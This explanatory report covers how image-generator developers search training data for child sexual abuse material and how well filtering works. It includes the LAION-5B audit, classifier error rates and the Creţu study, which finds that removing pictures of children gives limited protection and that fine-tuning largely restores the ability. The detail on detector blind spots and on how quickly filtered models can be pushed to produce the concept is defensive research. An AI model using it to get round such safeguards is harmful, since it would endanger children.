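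Treating the threshold as a safe limit would be risky. One actress seemed to have only 172 training pictures, yet the model drew her well. Another 12,177 pictures carried a slightly different spelling of her name. A developer who counted only the first spelling would have concluded that the model could not draw her.

The method also assumes that different people are about equally easy to learn, so that the result for one person with 300 pictures shows what would happen if another had 300. The threshold applies to a new face or style in a model that has already learned faces and painting in general from an enormous number of other pictures. It does not measure how many pictures a model needs to learn what a face is, and it does not cover fine-tuning, including personalisation.

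### Combining what the model has learned separately

A model can often draw two concepts together even if they never appeared together in its training data. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) uses the example of a cow jumping over a candlestick. A search of one model's training captions found two that contained both "cow" and "candlestick", but neither described such a scene. A filter that removed pictures showing the two together would have found nothing to remove.

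Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied this with pictures simple enough to control completely. Each showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small, which makes eight combinations. The researchers trained a model on large red circles and on pictures that differed from them only in shape, only in colour or only in size, then asked it for the other four combinations. The hardest was a small blue triangle, which differs from the large red circle in all three properties and from the other training pictures in two.

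The model learned to draw all of them. It first learned the combinations in its training data, then those that differed from a training combination in one property. It learned the small blue triangle last and quite suddenly, after about twice as much training as the easier new combinations. Okawa and colleagues explain that steady progress on one property can look like a sudden new ability. A picture is correct only if all three properties are right, so their accuracies multiply. If the model gets the shape right 90 percent of the time, the size 90 percent and the colour 20 percent, all three are right in about 16 percent of pictures, assuming the errors are independent. When colour accuracy reaches 90 percent, the figure rises to 73 percent.

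A model that fails a test of some combination halfway through training may already have learned most of what the combination requires, and a bit more training could supply the rest. The same order of learning partly appeared when the researchers used photographs of faces that varied in gender, hair colour and smile.

However, a model cannot always combine familiar concepts in new ways. Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colours, but when Okawa and colleagues asked for coloured pandas, it often changed the background or the lighting and left the panda black and white. They suspect that its training data had no pandas in other colours. They produced a similar failure on purpose by training a model on data in which every small object was a triangle. When they asked for small circles, it drew small triangles, because it could not learn from that data to separate small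 size from triangular shape.

Variety in the training pictures helps a model handle new combinations more than a larger number of pictures does. Sethi and colleagues trained models on simple shapes in many colours and tested them on pairs of shape and colour left out of training. With about 15,000 training pictures in every case, accuracy was near 40 percent when each shape had appeared in two colours on average, between 59 and 100 percent with four colours, and 100 percent with six or more. Adding pictures of the same pairs did not consistently improve accuracy. A model that has seen circles in six colours seems to learn that colour is independent of shape.

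Scenes with several objects are harder. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (*When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, 2026) made a grid of 100 combinations for each of three tasks and left more and more of them out of the training data. Accuracy on the missing combinations fell as more were left out. Models did best at giving two objects the right colours, less well with numbers of objects, and worst with positions. When they had to draw two kinds of object that had never appeared together in a training picture, they often drew only one.

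Despite these failures, a developer can't count on a combination being impossible just because no training picture contains it. The failures come from small models trained on deliberately thin data. A general image model has seen common subjects in a huge variety of settings, and composition worked best under that condition. Failures are also hard to predict from outside, as the panda example shows.

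### Removing pictures and removing concepts

Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, measured how a model's output changes when a picture is removed from its training data. Retraining a model for every picture removed would take far too long, so they built a generator out of about 22 smaller models, each trained on a different part of the data. To remove a picture's influence, they switched off every smaller model that had trained on it. They divided the data so that doing this never entirely removed the influence of any other picture. Then they generated again from the same noise and compared the results.

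With small training sets, such as 256 handwritten digits, the training picture that most influenced a generated picture usually looked like it. As the sets grew, each training picture had less influence, and some generated pictures could not be traced to any single source.

Dai and Gifford also removed whole classes from sets of digits and clothing, for instance every picture of the digit 7. The generator then produced that class less often, whether they switched models off or retrained without the class. The one exception was that the share of pictures classified as pullovers seemed to rise after retraining without pullovers. They blame the classifier, since pullovers, shirts and dresses look much alike in such tiny pictures. This is a reasonable guess, and it shows how hard it can be to tell whether a concept is gone when similar ones remain.

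The effect of deleting training pictures depends on what share of a concept's pictures is removed. If a dataset has a million pictures of dogs, deleting 400 leaves 99.96 percent of them, and the model will draw dogs as before. If it has 450 pictures of one politician, deleting 400 leaves 50, which is below every threshold that Verma and colleagues found. The model would probably fail to draw that politician by name, although it could still draw politicians in general. In the experiment with separate sets of faces, even replacing every picture with another of the same kind left the model nearly unchanged.

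Removing a concept means removing nearly all its examples from the training data, and it is unclear how many can remain. Okawa and colleagues suggest that imperfect filtering may be enough, because a model needs some minimum number of examples before it learns a concept. In their experiment, which used a training set of 5,000 pictures, about ten pictures of large blue circles were enough for the model to learn to change colours, while learning to change shapes took more. It is much safer to treat this minimum as an absolute number than as a share of the dataset. The same share of a billion pictures would be two million, but a few hundred were enough for faces and art styles in datasets of more than a billion. It is also safer to assume that the minimum is low until someone has measured it for the concept in question.

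A model may still be able to draw a concept after every picture of it has been removed, if the concept lies between others in the training data. Sethi and colleagues trained a model on circles with whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels. It drew radii in between, such as 12.5, correctly in 97 percent of cases. Beyond that range, every version of the model could still draw a radius of 24, but none could reliably draw 27. Filtering is therefore less likely to work for a concept that lies between others the model knows than for one well outside them.

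A model can also combine concepts it learned from different pictures, which makes filtering harder. If a developer wants a model that can't draw purple bicycles, deleting every picture of one will probably achieve little, because the model can learn the colour from flowers and the shape from other bicycles. The developer would have to delete nearly all pictures of bicycles or nearly all pictures of purple things, and the model would lose many harmless uses too. Creţu and colleagues tested this more drastic approach by filtering out pictures of children.

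Developers still have to delete individual abuse pictures. Each one records the abuse of a real child and is usually illegal to keep. Many also circulate in numerous copies, and models are most likely to reproduce duplicated pictures.

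## How is training data searched for child sexual abuse material?

Nobody can look through billions of pictures by hand, and in most countries a developer may not lawfully keep CSAM, even to study it. Software therefore does most of the searching, by comparing pictures' numerical fingerprints with those of known CSAM or by estimating how likely a picture is to show abuse. The developer passes doubtful cases to people permitted to view them. Each step makes different errors, so developers use several in a row.

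### Choosing the sources

The best-documented case is LAION-5B, a dataset that the German non-profit LAION assembled in 2022 and that developers used to train Stable Diffusion. According to LAION (2023), it has more than 5.85 billion entries drawn from Common Crawl, a free index of the web. The entries contain links and captions but no pictures, so anyone training a model on the dataset has to download them from the original sites.

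A developer can start by leaving out web addresses where child-protection organisations have found child sexual abuse material (CSAM). This takes almost no effort but catches little. When LAION later compared its links with a list of such addresses from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), only one matched. Much of the material is on ordinary sites. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that known CSAM in LAION-5B came from a wide range of places, including mainstream social media and popular adult video sites. Excluding all of those sites would also remove an enormous number of harmless pictures.

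### Hash matching

The next step is hash matching, which compares each image's fingerprint, or hash, with those of known abuse material. There are two kinds of hash, and they fail in different ways.

A cryptographic hash changes completely if anything in the file changes. Two files with the same hash are therefore almost certainly identical, but a search for matching hashes misses any copy that someone has resized or saved again. A perceptual hash describes roughly what the picture looks like. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends perceptual hashes because they can identify a known picture even after someone has resized or compressed it.

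A very simple perceptual hash shrinks a picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than average, which gives 64 yes-or-no values. A compressed copy might differ from the original in two of them, while an unrelated picture would typically differ in about 32. The program counts two pictures as a match if they differ in fewer values than a set limit. A higher limit finds more altered copies but produces more false matches. Tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA use more elaborate hashes, but their users face the same trade-off.

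The developer also needs a list of known fingerprints to compare against. The main holders of these lists are the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of abuse material in the United States, the IWF in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. Because these organisations can share fingerprints without sharing pictures, a developer can search for material that it is not allowed to possess.

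Black Forest Labs relies on the IWF's lists for this step but doesn't say how many pictures they helped it find or whether it matches exact or perceptual hashes, so outsiders can't judge how much material this step finds. The company also filters out lawful nudity, partly because a model could combine lawful features into an unlawful picture.

### Classifiers for material on no list

ROOST, which builds free online-safety software, points out in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that new abuse material matches no existing fingerprint. To find such material, developers use classifiers, which estimate from the picture itself how likely it is to show abuse. The developer chooses the score at which the classifier flags a picture. A lower threshold finds more abuse but also flags more harmless pictures.

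Tech Policy Press compares two ways of building these classifiers. A company can train one on real abuse material with the help of an organisation permitted to hold it, or it can combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, which requires no illegal pictures. The second method can miss abuse when the nudity isn't explicit or the child's face isn't visible, and it would presumably flag some innocent family photographs. A classifier trained on real cases can recognise a broader range of signs.

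The detection tool OpenAI announced in November 2026 is a classifier of the first kind. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the company trained and tested it with NCMEC's help on access-controlled material from past cases. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card covering data handling, duplicate removal, performance and known limitations. According to ROOST, no developer of a CSAM classifier had published one before.

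According to Newsroom America, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer user-uploaded pictures than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Each flag is therefore about twice as likely to be correct. For example, if the existing tool raised 100 flags and 20 were correct, the new one would raise 52, of which about 20 would be correct, so the correct share would rise from 20 to 38 percent.

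Outside companies also tested the classifier. At fal, which hosts image generators, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. These are good results for services that screen their users' pictures, but none comes from a scraped training set.

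The classifier is much less reliable at detecting abuse images of Black children than those of other children. Rodriguez and colleagues report that its main signal flagged about 61.3 percent of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups. The signal missed two and a half to four times as large a share of the images tagged as Black. If a developer relied on it alone to clean a dataset, abuse images of Black children would be more likely to remain.

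Rodriguez and colleagues warn that racial categories used in the United States do not measure physical appearance, and that classifiers trained on other collections, such as the British police's, probably perform differently. Outsiders cannot tell whether rival classifiers are better or worse, because their makers publish no comparable figures. According to ROOST, OpenAI's card reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children and no tests on video.

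### Why most flags can be wrong

Abuse material is so rare in scraped training data that even a very accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms. As an invented example, suppose that a dataset has one billion pictures, of which 1,000 are illegal, and that a classifier detects 95 percent of the illegal pictures and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. It would flag 950 illegal pictures and about one million legal ones.

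The classifier finds 950 of the illegal pictures and misses 50. It also flags 0.1 percent of 999,999,000 harmless pictures, which is almost exactly a million. Only about one flag in 1,050 is correct. In general, if $p$ is the share of pictures that are illegal, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)}$$

The table compares this dataset with a small test set in which half the pictures are illegal. The classifier is the same in both cases, and all the numbers are again invented.

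| | Test set | Scraped dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal pictures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Other pictures | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Illegal pictures flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Other pictures flagged | 1 | about 1,000,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A developer who saw only the test result would badly underestimate the number of false alarms. According to ROOST, OpenAI's model card explains this difference between test sets and real traffic. The 72 percent that fal reported is possible only if abuse is much more common than in this example, or if the threshold for a high-confidence flag keeps false alarms extremely rare.

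For half the flags in the scraped dataset to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million. If a second classifier with the same error rates checked only the flagged pictures, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, about 900 illegal pictures and 1,000 harmless ones would remain flagged. It would miss about 50 of the illegal pictures that the first had caught. In practice, a harmless picture that one classifier wrongly flags is more likely than average to be wrongly flagged by another, so the second check would remove fewer false alarms than this.

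To clean the training data, the developer could delete everything the classifier flagged. A million pictures are only 0.1 percent of this dataset, and losing them would hardly affect the model. But if the developer sent a million reports to the authorities, the 950 real ones would be hard to find. Developers can therefore tolerate many more errors when they delete pictures than when they report them.

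### Captions and adult-content scores

Developers can also search the captions for suspicious words and use software that estimates how likely a picture is to show nudity or sex. LAION filtered in both ways before it released LAION-5B, but abuse material remained in the dataset.

David Thiel, who led a Stanford audit of LAION's dataset, explained to Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, some of the reasons its filters missed abuse material. People who post abuse pictures don't usually label them as such. LAION also used a model to compare the pictures themselves with a list of unwanted terms, but some of the terms were legal concepts that an image model is unlikely to have learned. Thiel thought the filters had undoubtedly removed some abuse material, and that LAION could have removed all the known material by working with a child-safety organisation during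 the crawl.

The adult-content scores were more useful for narrowing the search. Most of the abuse images that auditors later found had very high scores, so auditors could start with the high-scoring entries instead of checking billions in order. But a high score doesn't distinguish abuse from lawful pornography, and this filter misses abuse images with low scores.

The data used to build nudity detectors also needs checking. Researchers have built such detectors with NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 pictures. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 pictures in it that the Centre knows or suspects to be abuse material or other harmful pictures of minors. More than 120 show identified or known victims. The Centre used image matching and manual review but did not search for abuse material that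 was new to it, so the true number may be higher.

That is roughly one picture in a thousand, a far higher share than anyone has found in LAION-5B. The dataset had been available for download since June 2019, and the identified pictures were removed only after the Centre sent a removal notice. The Centre found more than 250 academic works that cited or used NudeNet, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the pictures and 29 had relied on the classifier. Researchers who used only the classifier did not need to download the pictures, but their work still depended on a collection that nobody had properly checked.

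### Who is allowed to look

A developer can delete hash matches without opening them, but someone has to look at the more serious classifier flags to tell abuse from false alarms. To get free access to OpenAI's classifier, an organisation must have a way to review flagged pictures and report them to NCMEC. ROOST notes that other free tools for detecting new CSAM come with the same condition.

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) states that United States law prevents companies from using CSAM, even simulated material, to test their models' safeguards. A developer searching training data for CSAM therefore cannot collect examples and measure how many its filter misses, as the developer of a spam filter can. It has to rely on an authorised organisation for examples, confirmation of doubtful cases and much of the evidence that the filter works.

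Kale, Portnoff and colleagues report in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that no standard test sets exist, so nobody can easily compare two companies' filters. They suggest using harmless concepts as proxies to study how thoroughly a developer must clean a dataset to keep a model from learning a concept. Such experiments can measure the effect of leaving some pictures behind, but not how many abuse pictures a particular filter leaves in a real dataset.

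Human review also harms the people who do it. Kale and colleagues list trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder among the risks of seeing this material. In the invented example, reviewers who checked every flag would open a million pictures to confirm 950. Better classifiers would give them fewer pictures to check, but a higher proportion would show real abuse. Review software can reduce the exposure somewhat, for example by blurring pictures.

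### Reports and what they leave out

A company that finds abuse material should report it as well as delete it, because a report can help investigators identify a victim or an offender, or get the original picture taken down. OpenAI's developer guide advises companies to include any information that would help route the report to the right country and identify a suspect. For scraped data, the most useful detail is often where the picture came from.

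In 2025, Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of items in data it had gathered to train AI models as child sexual abuse material. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) reports that Amazon removed the items before training, but that child-safety officials said the company had given no information about their source. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon replied that when it set up this reporting channel in 2024, it told NCMEC that it would not have the information needed for actionable reports.

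The reports also made the public statistics misleading. NCMEC received nearly half a million reports marked "Generative AI" in the first half of 2025, about 380,000 of them from Amazon. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, all of Amazon's reports were hash matches with known CSAM, and Amazon said that none of the material it had reported was AI-generated. The label covered both pictures that a model made and pictures that a company found while preparing to train one, but many readers took the total as a flood of AI-generated abuse pictures.

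Amazon's total is much larger than anything found in LAION-5B, but the two can't be compared directly. NewsX reports that nearly all of Amazon's material came from outside sources, such as the public web, and that the company said it tends to over-report. A loose matching threshold would add false matches, and the same picture may account for many reports. Amazon may also have searched a larger collection or used a method that finds altered copies. Without more detail about the data, nobody outside the company can tell how much each factor contributed to the total.

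### The audit of LAION-5B

Some developers had suspected for months that LAION-5B contained abuse material. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) traces warnings in online forums back to April 2023. But nobody had measured the problem, and people could not lawfully search for the material to check. Thiel told Hendrix that anyone who came across it would have had to report it.

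In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) combined hash matching with classifiers and a search for similar pictures. He told Hendrix that his team began in about September 2023, after someone from outside Stanford reported suspicious entries. The team sent links to the PhotoDNA service, which fetched the pictures and compared them with known abuse material, so the researchers never had to download or view the pictures.

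The service accepted five links per second by default. Checking all 5.85 billion entries at that rate would have taken about 37 years, so the team started with those that had the highest adult-content scores. The team sent any matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff could lawfully look at them. The staff excluded false matches and pictures in which they couldn't judge the person's age.

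The team then used confirmed matches to find more candidates. A model can represent each picture as a list of numbers, with similar subjects getting similar lists. The researchers looked for entries whose lists were closest to those of confirmed abuse pictures. In one part of the dataset, 27 matches led to 2,773 search results, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. The Centre checked the matches first because searching from a false match would have returned the wrong pictures.

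The similarity search produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates across the dataset, and the team ran them through PhotoDNA. The team also used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to look for abuse in pictures that matched no known fingerprint, and sent the highest-scoring ones to the Centre. NCMEC supplied exact hashes, which the researchers could compare with those of LAION's pictures.

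The audit found more than 3,000 suspected items, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’*. Outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, about one in every 5.8 million entries in the dataset. The true number was probably higher, because about 30 percent of the links the team checked no longer worked, and abuse pictures are more likely than most to disappear from the web. Developers who downloaded the pictures earlier may therefore have trained on abuse material that was offline by the time of the audit. Thiel said his gut feeling was that the dataset contained two to five times as much as his team had found.

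### Withdrawal and Re-LAION-5B

LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. It later complained that it had heard about the findings only on the 19th, and from a journalist instead of from Stanford. That criticism is fair regardless of how good LAION's original filters were, because earlier notice would have let it act sooner.

If LAION had removed only the illegal entries from its public dataset, anyone could have compared the old and new versions to get a list of links to abuse material. Thiel told Hendrix that this problem had made him less optimistic about simply deleting the links.

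LAION released a cleaned version of the dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 (LAION, 2024). In early 2023, it had computed exact hashes of the dataset's pictures to prevent people from secretly replacing the pictures behind the links. To clean the dataset, it compared these hashes with hashes from its partners and removed every match without opening a link. The table shows the matches from each partner's list.

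| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford audit | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The lists overlap, so the total is 2,236 entries. The Canadian list was about six times as long as the IWF's but produced more than sixty times as many matches. LAION doesn't explain this difference. The IWF's files may more often have been slightly altered copies, which exact hashes can't match. Even so, the result suggests that developers should use lists from more than one organisation. Black Forest Labs names only the IWF as a partner for this step.

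LAION calls its total of 2,236 links an upper bound, because many of the links were probably dead. But that limit applies only to pictures whose exact files appeared on its partners' lists. It excludes altered copies and abuse that no organisation had yet recorded, so it can't rule out Thiel's higher estimate, although LAION says it refutes claims of many thousands. LAION also infers that about 1,228 of the links were dead by subtracting Stanford's 1,008 validated items from this total. That assumes Stanford had validated every live link, but outside organisations had confirmed only about a third of the items Stanford suspected.

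To catch some of the unlisted material, LAION also removed entries that combined a very high adult-content score with suspicious words. Together with the hash matches, this removed about 65 million entries, roughly 29,000 for every suspected link on a list. A stricter version removed 176 million, including most of the adult content. Removing so many entries also let LAION publish the cleaned dataset without singling out the few thousand suspected links, which are hidden among tens of millions of others. Other organisations can compare their own copies with the cleaned dataset to find which entries to delete.

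After its dataset had been public for over a year, LAION concluded that current filters alone are not reliable enough and that anyone who builds a dataset from the web should use hash lists from expert organisations.

### Models trained before the clean-up

Re-LAION-5B changed the data available for future training, but not the models that developers had already trained. Thiel told Hendrix in December 2023 that most of the harm was in the models, and that probably thousands of models were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone.

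Retraining those models without the 2,236 entries would probably not have removed their ability to produce CSAM either, since removing particular pictures seldom removes an ability. Thiel attributed that ability to a combination of material in the training data, including ordinary pictures of children and pictures of adult sexual activity. Retraining would still have removed the influence of pictures of real children being abused, but Kale and colleagues note that it is prohibitively expensive. Researchers also can't easily check whether a finished model has memorised such pictures, because current methods for extracting training data would require prompting for CSAM, which is illegal in the United States.

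Stanford therefore recommended that people stop distributing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. Thiel told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms should stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion, particularly those that lacked safeguards and were often used to make abusive images. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion, had removed version 1.5 from the hosting site Hugging Face by September 2024. The removal made the model harder to find but did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

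Thiel argued that developers of future datasets would have to do something more drastic than remove a few thousand links. They could leave out explicit pictures, as Black Forest Labs now tries to do, or pictures of children.

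## What happens when every picture of a child is filtered out?

Creţu and colleagues (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) trained image models from scratch, with and without filtering out pictures of children, and compared how easily each model could draw a child. Every filter they tried missed some children, so they studied perfect removal separately, using a cartoon character that did not exist when the model's developers collected its training data.

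### Why ordinary pictures of children

A model can combine concepts it learned separately, so deleting known CSAM is not enough. Creţu and colleagues split the legal definition of CSAM into two concepts, "a person under 18" and "sexually explicit conduct". To keep a model from combining them, a developer has to remove at least one. Removing either also removes the CSAM, because it contains both.

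The researchers removed children because "child" is a narrower and clearer concept than "sexually explicit conduct". People disagree about what counts as sexually explicit, so a filter for it is hard to build and check. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 left out the pictures that scored highest for adult content, but other researchers found that the model could still produce sexual images. A developer could also remove every picture of a person. One earlier group did so and couldn't get the model to draw anyone, but few customers would want such a model.

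The study's definition of a child covers any depiction of a human under 18, including paintings, sculptures and pictures that show only part of a body. With a narrower definition, a model could still learn a child's proportions from statues, for example, and the look of skin from photographs of adults.

The researchers could not lawfully or ethically test for CSAM itself, so they used a harmless proxy concept, a child wearing glasses. The filter removes images of children but leaves images of adults wearing glasses, which stand in for images of adult sexual conduct. Like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable a person is and how young they look.

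### How many children a filter finds

To test a filter, researchers need pictures that people have already labelled. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025) provides 10,000 of them. They come from CC3M, a public collection of web pictures with unusually clean captions, and were selected by software as showing people. Two researchers labelled each picture by apparent age, without looking up who was in it. They found a child in 1,675 pictures and none in 8,262, and could not agree on the other 63.

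The best detector that Kireev and colleagues tried found only 75.3 percent of the children. Captions often don't mention a child who is plainly in the picture, such as a young athlete in a race. Most automatic age estimators work from faces, so they miss a child who is facing away.

*Neglected Risks* (Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues, 2025) reported much higher accuracy, up to 99.0 percent, but on an easier task. Its aim was to protect children's privacy, so it did not need to detect drawings or children whose faces were hidden. According to Creţu and colleagues, the study also measured detection only on pictures whose captions contained words such as "children" or "family". A filter meant to stop a model from learning what children look like has to catch the pictures left out of this test as well.

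Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 methods on the labelled CC3M pictures and on 2,000 pictures from LAION-Face, a part of LAION's data in which software had detected human faces. The table shows what share of the child pictures some of these methods found and what share of the other pictures they wrongly flagged.

| Method | CC3M: found / false alarms | LAION-Face: found / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
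| "Child" or "children" in the caption | 10.6% / 0.3% | 5.5% / 0.5% |
| Language model reading the caption | 58.8% / 5.9% | 67.5% / 7.0% |
| Best method using the picture alone | 87.9% / 10.9% | 86.1% / 7.1% |
| Best method using picture and caption | 93.9% / 35.0% | 92.4% / 13.3% |
| Filter used for training | 93.9% / 35.0% | 87.3% / 18.1% |

The best method on CC3M flagged a picture if a model that answers questions about pictures flagged it or if the caption contained any of hundreds of words that can refer to children. The caption search also looked inside longer words, so "celebration" matched because it contains "brat". Rules like this find a few more children but also raise many false alarms.

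For LAION-Face, the most accurate method would have cost about $23,400 in fees and taken far too long. So the researchers used the method they had used on CC3M, although it found only 87.3 percent of the children.

They then estimated how many pictures of children remained after filtering. About 41.9 percent of the 2.27 million CC3M pictures show people, and 16.9 percent of those show a child, or roughly 160,000 pictures. The filter missed 6.1 percent of them, or about 9,800. LAION-Face had about 4.1 million pictures of children, and the filter missed 12.7 percent, or about 519,000. The 519,000 figure is rough because it is based on only 237 labelled pictures of children. Sampling error in the detection rate alone could put the true number between about 350,000 and 690,000.

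The filter also removed many pictures without children. It deleted 27.2 percent of CC3M, although only about 7 percent of the pictures show a child, so roughly three in four deletions were mistakes. In LAION-Face, where children are more common, about three in five deletions were mistakes.

Filtering at this level is expensive, but a company that can train a large model can afford it. Labelling the 34.3 million LAION-Face pictures took eight processors nine days. At that rate, two billion pictures would take about 100,000 processor hours, but a developer could reuse the labels for later models.

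### Counting attempts

Creţu and colleagues measure a model's safety with a game, an idea they took from cryptography. The player may first alter the model, then chooses a prompt and some starting noise and generates a picture. The player wins if the picture has the properties they wanted. These can include an age range, a realistic style or the likeness of a particular person, so the same model may be harder to beat when the requirements are stricter.

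Let $r$ be the probability of winning with one picture. The probability of at least one win in $n$ independent attempts is then $1-(1-r)^n$. The researchers use the smallest $n$ that makes a win at least 95 percent likely:

$$1-(1-r)^n \ge 0.95$$

If half of all attempts succeed, the probability of at least one success is about 0.94 after four attempts and 0.97 after five, so the attempt count is 5. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the count is 299. For a small success rate $r$, the count is close to $3/r$, so a person needs about ten times as many attempts if a safeguard makes success ten times rarer.

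How much protection a given count offers depends on how long each attempt takes. The researchers would call a model secure against a particular strategy if

$$t_1 + t_2\,Q \ge t_{\max}$$

Here $Q$ is the number of attempts, $t_1$ is the time needed to alter the model, $t_2$ is the time needed to make and check one picture, and $t_{\max}$ is the delay the developer wants to impose. They suggest a long delay, such as 20 years. If each picture takes ten seconds, 299 attempts take about 50 minutes. A delay of 20 years would require about 63 million attempts, so no more than about one attempt in 21 million could succeed.

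Users of a hosted model usually can't alter it, so its safety depends on $Q$. A high $Q$ does little to protect an open-weight model if a short round of fine-tuning lowers $Q$ again. The developer of an open-weight model needs $t_1$ to be long, ideally as long as it takes to train a new model from scratch.

### What the filtered models could still draw

For each dataset, the researchers trained one model on a filtered version and one on an unfiltered version. Both models used the design of the first Stable Diffusion models. The researchers kept everything else the same, including the order of the pictures and the random noise, so differences between the two models should come mostly from the filter.

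Whether a picture shows a child is partly a matter of opinion, so the researchers asked 1,135 people to rate the pictures. Each picture received about five ratings, from −3 (very confident that it does not show a child wearing glasses) to 3 (very confident that it does). A rating above zero counted as a success, and $r$ was the share of all ratings that were successes.

Filtering made the proxy concept only slightly harder to produce. The filtered model needed 12 attempts when trained on CC3M and 9 when trained on LAION-Face. An automated search for more effective wording lowered these figures to 9 and 7. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026), a report from the research centre where Creţu works, puts the extra effort at up to about 10 attempts.

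The filter looks weaker when measured by these counts than by success rates. An attempt count of 12 means between 22 and 24 percent of attempts succeeded. If the unfiltered CC3M model needed only two attempts, as Koltermann's figure implies, at least 77 percent of its attempts succeeded. The filter would then have prevented more than two-thirds of the successes. That substantially lowers the chance of success for someone who makes one picture, but it hardly delays someone who can make another in a few seconds.

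The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on a small set of ordinary pictures of children. The set did not need to include children wearing glasses, because the models had already learned about glasses from pictures of adults. After fine-tuning, the CC3M model needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the LAION-Face model needed no more than its counterpart.

The people in the pictures changed as well. In the table, the first figure is the change in raters' confidence compared with the unfiltered model, after adjusting for style and quality. The second is the average age raters gave the children in successful pictures.

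| Model | CC3M: confidence / age | LAION-Face: confidence / age |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | baseline / 7.6 | baseline / 7.4 |
| Filtered | −2.38 / 15.0 | −2.06 / 15.4 |
| Filtered, then fine-tuned | −0.90 / 11.3 | −0.42 / 9.9 |

Without fine-tuning, the children generated by the filtered models looked seven or eight years older. The study does not establish why. Detectors may miss older teenagers most often because they are hard to tell from adults, so the pictures of children left in the training data would show mainly teenagers. The models may also have relied on what they had learned about adults. After fine-tuning, the adjusted age gap shrank to 2.6 years on CC3M and 3.3 on LAION-Face.

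The age shift makes the attempt counts harder to interpret. The average apparent age was about 15, so many pictures must have been close to the line between teenager and adult, where raters easily disagree. Because $r$ averages individual ratings, a picture that convinced only two of five raters still added to it. Under a stricter rule, such as requiring most raters to see a child under 12, the filtered models would have needed more attempts, perhaps many more, but the study does not report such a count. The legal threshold is 18, however, so filtering does not solve the problem if the model can still draw teenagers.

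Filtering also made no detectable difference when the researchers personalised the models to a particular child. This test was small, with three child actors, ten pictures of each per model and five raters from the research team. A modest benefit could have gone unnoticed, but there is little reason to expect a large one, because a personalised model gets the child's appearance from the new pictures rather than the original dataset.

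The filtered models could still draw children, which is not surprising. Verma and colleagues found that a few hundred pictures were enough for Stable Diffusion to imitate one person or one art style, and the filtered CC3M still had about 9,800 pictures of children. The comparison is loose, because "child" is a much broader concept than a single face. But it suggests that a filter would have to find far more than 94 percent of the children to leave a model with too few examples.

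### When no picture is left

A better detector could miss fewer pictures, so Creţu and colleagues also asked what a flawless one would achieve. Because they could not build a dataset with no children in it, they tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a concept it could not have learned. They chose Sprigatito, a green, cat-like Pokémon that first appeared in November 2022, after the model was trained. For this concept, all three parts of the model had in effect been trained on perfectly filtered data.

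The researchers prompted the model with the character's name and 20 written descriptions, five times each, and never got a recognisable Sprigatito. They then fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of the character. After that, it drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 pictures, which corresponds to an attempt count of 2.

The name might have helped, since "gatito" is Spanish for "kitten" and the model could already generate pictures of cats. The researchers repeated the test with the letters scrambled. The character was then harder to combine with glasses, but after more extensive fine-tuning, 85 of 100 pictures showed both.

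The failed prompts are encouraging for hosted models. They suggest that a model trained without any examples of a concept may be unable to produce it on request, which the results from imperfectly filtered models did not come close to showing. But the evidence is weak. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 percent. At that rate, about 100 attempts would be very likely to produce at least one success, and a patient person could make them in less than an hour.

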